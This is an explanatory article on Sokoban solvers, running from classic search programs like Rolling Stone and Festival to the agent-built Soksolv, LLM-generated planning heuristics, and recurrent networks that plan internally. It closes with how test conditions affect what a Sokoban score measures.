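The program still needs a way to choose which positions to explore first. Healey shows a level on which one obvious method, preferring positions with more boxes on targets, leads straight into a deadlock.

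### From 57 levels to all 90

For many years, researchers tested Sokoban programs on XSokoban, a set of 90 classic levels whose solutions take 97 to 674 pushes. *Sokoban: Enhancing General Single-Agent Search Methods Using Domain Knowledge* (2001) describes three years of work on a solver called Rolling Stone. Junghanns and Schaeffer added one technique at a time and counted how many levels the program could solve.

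| Technique added | Levels solved |
|---|---|
| Estimate of the pushes still needed | 0 |
| Table of visited positions | 5 |
| Promising pushes first | 4 |
| Table of small deadlocks | 5 |
| Merged pushes in tunnels | 6 |
| Merged pushes into the target area | 17 |
| No alternatives once a box can go straight to its target | 24 |
| Side searches for deadlocks among a few boxes | 48 |
| No pushes unrelated to recent ones | 50 |
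| Estimates that may be too high | 54 |
| Restarts with a different order of pushes | 57 |

Each version could examine up to 20 million positions per level, which took one to three hours on a processor of the time. Raising the limit to 200 million solved only two more levels, but adding the side searches doubled the number of levels solved. After a push, these searches test whether that box and a few others are already stuck, and the program stores the pattern to recognise it elsewhere.

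General-purpose planners did much worse. Blackbox, a leading planner of the late 1990s, took 90 seconds on a level with two boxes and only 903 ways to place them. Rolling Stone solved the first XSokoban level, which has six boxes, in less than a second.

Yaron Shoham's program Festival was the first to solve all 90 levels, in 2020. Shoham and Schaeffer, in *The FESS Algorithm*, report a total time of 229 seconds. Festival examined about 77,600 positions for the whole set, while Rolling Stone could use up 20 million on one level without solving it. It spends more time on each position and tracks four measures separately:

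- how many boxes it has put on targets in a workable order
- how many separate areas the boxes divide the board into
- how many links between rooms the boxes obstruct
- how many boxes are in areas that will soon be cut off

Festival also merges consecutive pushes of the same box, which turns the 97 pushes of the first level into nine choices. Its solutions are about 18% longer than the best known ones. Rolling Stone was designed to find solutions with as few pushes as possible, which is harder, although its later techniques did not guarantee this.

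Sokoban Solver Statistics' *XSokoban* (2025) lists four published programs that solve all 90 levels, three of them within two minutes per level, and concludes that the set is no longer a suitable benchmark. All 90 levels have their targets clustered in a corner or a single room. Culberson's proof doesn't cover this layout, and solvers often use special methods for it.

### Two weeks of work by Claude agents

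In *Building and Solving Sokoban*, an earlier post about a simple solver, Healey described complex levels as out of reach for automated programs. Healey wrote none of the code for Soksolv. One session of Claude Opus 5.5 ran for 14 days and assigned tasks to about 430 subagents, which were separate runs of three Claude models. This would have cost about $3,500 at Anthropic's developer prices, but Healey used a $100 subscription. Experiments and benchmark runs also took 15,000 processor-hours, equivalent to eight processors running for 78 days.

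The agents started with a brute-force search. Each experiment tested one idea against the best version so far, which the agents could not change. Healey set several rules:

- The solver could not use machine learning, which would have made it harder to audit.
- The agents could not read the code of rival solvers.
- The program could not contain solutions to particular levels.
- It had to be in the programming language Go and use at most 15 GB of memory.

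A separate checker, which the agents weren't allowed to edit, replayed every solution on the original level. New rules for discarding positions also had to pass a test against 2,632 known solutions, and a rule failed if it would have cut off any of them. This test caught two faulty rules. It matters because a wrong deadlock rule can make a solver miss a solution without producing an invalid move. Healey had worried that the agents would cheat but found no sign of it.

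The final benchmarks were the Large Test Suite, with 3,272 levels, and the Open Test Suite, with 10,043. Together they contain 9,756 different levels, which average 16 boxes and about 160 pushes per solution. With ten minutes per level, Soksolv solved ten more levels than Festival in the first suite and 18 more in the second. It solved 24 levels that no program had solved before, and was about 3.2 times as fast in total on the levels that other solvers could also solve.

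Healey ran Festival on the same hardware, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the lead is only about 0.3% of the first suite and 0.2% of the second. The levels Healey used to measure progress also came to include both suites, so the agents may have tuned the solver to them. A test on new levels would show how much of the lead remains.

Healey chose the goal, the rules, the measures of success and the experimental method, and directed the session throughout, dictating to a phone about half the time. Healey thinks solver design suits agents well because progress can be measured by the number of levels solved and the time taken. Most real programming projects have no such clear score.

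The agents weren't allowed to read rival code, but researchers have published descriptions of tunnel moves, deadlock tables and similar methods for more than two decades, and the models had probably seen many of them in training. Junghanns and Schaeffer had to work out many of these methods for the first time, on far slower computers, so their three years and Soksolv's two weeks aren't directly comparable. Still, building a solver that beats the best existing one takes much more than knowing the techniques.

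Some levels in both suites remain unsolved. Sokoban Solver Statistics reported in 2025 that existing programs could not solve large levels, or even many medium-sized ones. No solver that has to write out its moves will be able to solve Potma's longer chains of rooms.

### Estimates for a planner

A model can also write just one part of a solver. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had models write heuristics, functions that estimate how many more actions it takes to reach the goal from a given position. An existing planner then explored the positions with the lowest estimates first. A bad heuristic may slow the planner down or stop it from finishing in time, but it can't make the planner accept an invalid plan.

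For each domain, the model received the formal rules, two example tasks, and finished heuristics for two other domains. It wrote 25 candidate heuristics in Python. The researchers tested them on 99 training tasks, kept the one that solved the most, and ran it on 90 test tasks, most of them much larger. The largest Sokoban training level had four boxes, and the largest test level had 79. All the experiments cost about $7 in total.

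The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1. FF is a standard heuristic that works in any domain. The last column gives the model's success when it wrote plans directly in the study of eight domains described earlier. That study used different tasks of similar size, so only large differences between that column and the others are meaningful.

| Domain | Search without a heuristic | FF heuristic | R1's heuristic | R1 planning directly |
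|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 7% | 27% | 73% | 42% |
| Childsnack | 10% | 19% | 24% | 73% |
| Floortile | 1% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| Miconic | 33% | 82% | 100% | 60% |
| Rovers | 13% | 31% | 36% | 20% |
| Sokoban | 27% | 34% | 33% | 22% |
| Spanner | 33% | 33% | 78% | 84% |
| Transport | 9% | 32% | 66% | 36% |
| All | 17% | 34% | 52% | 44% |

Overall, R1's heuristics solved 373 of the 720 tasks, while the FF heuristic solved 243 in the same slow Python planner. Corrêa and colleagues also tried standard heuristics in a much faster C++ planner, and the best of these solved 324.

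In Sokoban, however, R1's heuristic solved 30 levels, one fewer than FF and only six more than a search with no heuristic. A heuristic that just counts unfinished goals solved 42 in the C++ planner. R1's largest gains over FF came in Spanner and Blocksworld, which can be solved by a simple procedure. Its Spanner function assigns each loose nut the nearest unused spanner and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough spanners, so it detects dead ends. Dead ends are much harder to detect in Sokoban. Floortile can also be solved by a set procedure, but R1's heuristic did worse than FF there.

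R1 wrote each function in a single reply and got no feedback on how it performed. The Soksolv agents ran many experiments and built the whole solver, so R1's poor result in Sokoban is weak evidence of what newer models can achieve with repeated testing.

Writing code doesn't always help. In Childsnack, the sandwich-making domain, R1 did far better when it wrote the plans itself. It could probably follow the recipe in its reasoning tokens, whereas the planner had to search through many equivalent ways to make the same sandwiches.

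*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea to problems with numerical quantities. The models write the heuristics in Rust, and in many cases the results match those of the best specialised planners.

### Scoring functions that change during a game

The scoring functions in TetrisBench are also heuristics, but the models can revise them during play. Li gave both players the same sequence of pieces and ran hundreds of games for each pair of models. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote its function most often, 2.68 times per game, and won 60.3% of its games. Gemini 3 Pro won slightly more and made fewer than half as many changes. Some other models switched between strategies without settling on one.

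The functions worked best on clean, even boards. In one game, Claude Opus 4.5 played perfectly for 21 rounds but lost to a former competitive player, 15,700 points to 22,300. The player kept the surface much more uneven than the models usually do, but left at most one hole. Li thinks the models' functions weren't designed to judge such boards.

A win in TetrisBench therefore reflects how well the agent writes a formula and decides when to replace it, not whether the agent can work out where a piece will land.

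### Small networks trained only on Sokoban

A program can also learn to play Sokoban without anyone writing a solver. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez and colleagues trained small neural networks by rewarding them for moving boxes onto targets. Such a network receives the board as input before every move and keeps its internal state between moves, so earlier calculations remain available.

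In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained a version with 1.29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. They used 900,000 generated levels from Boxoban, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The outer squares are always walls, so a level has at most 64 floor squares and about 38 million positions. Training took two billion moves, according to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of how the network plans.

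The success rates depend on which Boxoban levels the test uses. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the original network solved 99% of ordinary levels. On the medium set, which contains levels that earlier networks had failed, it solved 91.5%, and a higher-capacity version solved 94%. The higher-capacity version solved 80% of the hard set.

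Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has roughly 6,000 times as many parameters as the small network, yet it solved only about a third of the GridProbe levels when playing turn by turn from text, and those levels had fewer boxes. Model size is therefore a poor guide to success in Sokoban, and a small network trained enough on one type of level can do very well on that type.

That success doesn't extend to Sokoban in general. The part of the network that chooses moves works only on 10-by-10 boards. After Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part, the network solved a 13-by-17 level from XSokoban but failed a 16-by-16 zig-zag level included in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

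Taufeeque and colleagues also found evidence of a plan inside the network. A simple formula could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead from the network's internal state, with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers could change where the network pushed the boxes by altering that state. Six extra rounds of calculation before the first move raised the success rate by 4.7%, apparently because the network was less likely to push the first box too early. Without those extra rounds, the network often walked in circles, and its plan changed faster during these detours than at other times.

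*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of this carried-over state. It compared networks that kept the state with networks that started afresh at every move, giving both about the same amount of computation per move. The networks that kept it did better at every amount of computation tested and reached their best results with only two to four layers (successive stages of calculation). The others kept improving with more layers, up to 16 at the largest amount. A test that withholds a player's earlier work may therefore make it look worse at planning, as in the 8-puzzle experiment that omitted the previous boards from each prompt.

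### The same game as a different test

Claude Opus 5.5 led the session that produced Soksolv, but it found the shortest solution to only 10.1% of the boards in Cheng and Ling's sliding-tile test, which didn't allow tools. A standard search program would have quickly found the shortest solution to all of them. The two results measure different abilities, since the first involved producing a solver and the second required solving puzzles without one.

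| What the model does | What does the searching | What mostly limits the score |
|---|---|---|
| Writes all the moves in one answer | the model | tracking the board and searching ahead |
| Plays turn by turn | the model | reading the board and avoiding deadlocks |
| Describes the level to a planner | an existing program | describing the board correctly |
| Writes a heuristic | an existing program | knowledge of the game and search time |
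| Writes a complete solver | the model's own program | programming, testing and search time |

Small levels no longer test planning when the model can write and run code. A short program that searches every position could solve all the GridProbe levels, so a perfect score would show that the model can write a standard search algorithm and load the level into it. Larger levels require better programming and more computing time. A model with internet access could download the Festival solver instead of writing its own.

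Without code, the same levels test whether the model can search in its reasoning tokens. This is worth measuring, but it doesn't predict how well an agent with a computer would do, so a low score in one setting doesn't contradict a high score in the other.

A Sokoban score is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states whether the model could run code, use existing solvers or search the web, and how much time, memory and feedback it had. For conventional programs, Sokoban Solver Statistics lists each one's version, settings, time limit and processor. Curry, one of the four programs that solve all 90 classic levels, had 24 hours per level instead of the usual ten minutes. It solved 54 of the levels within ten minutes each.
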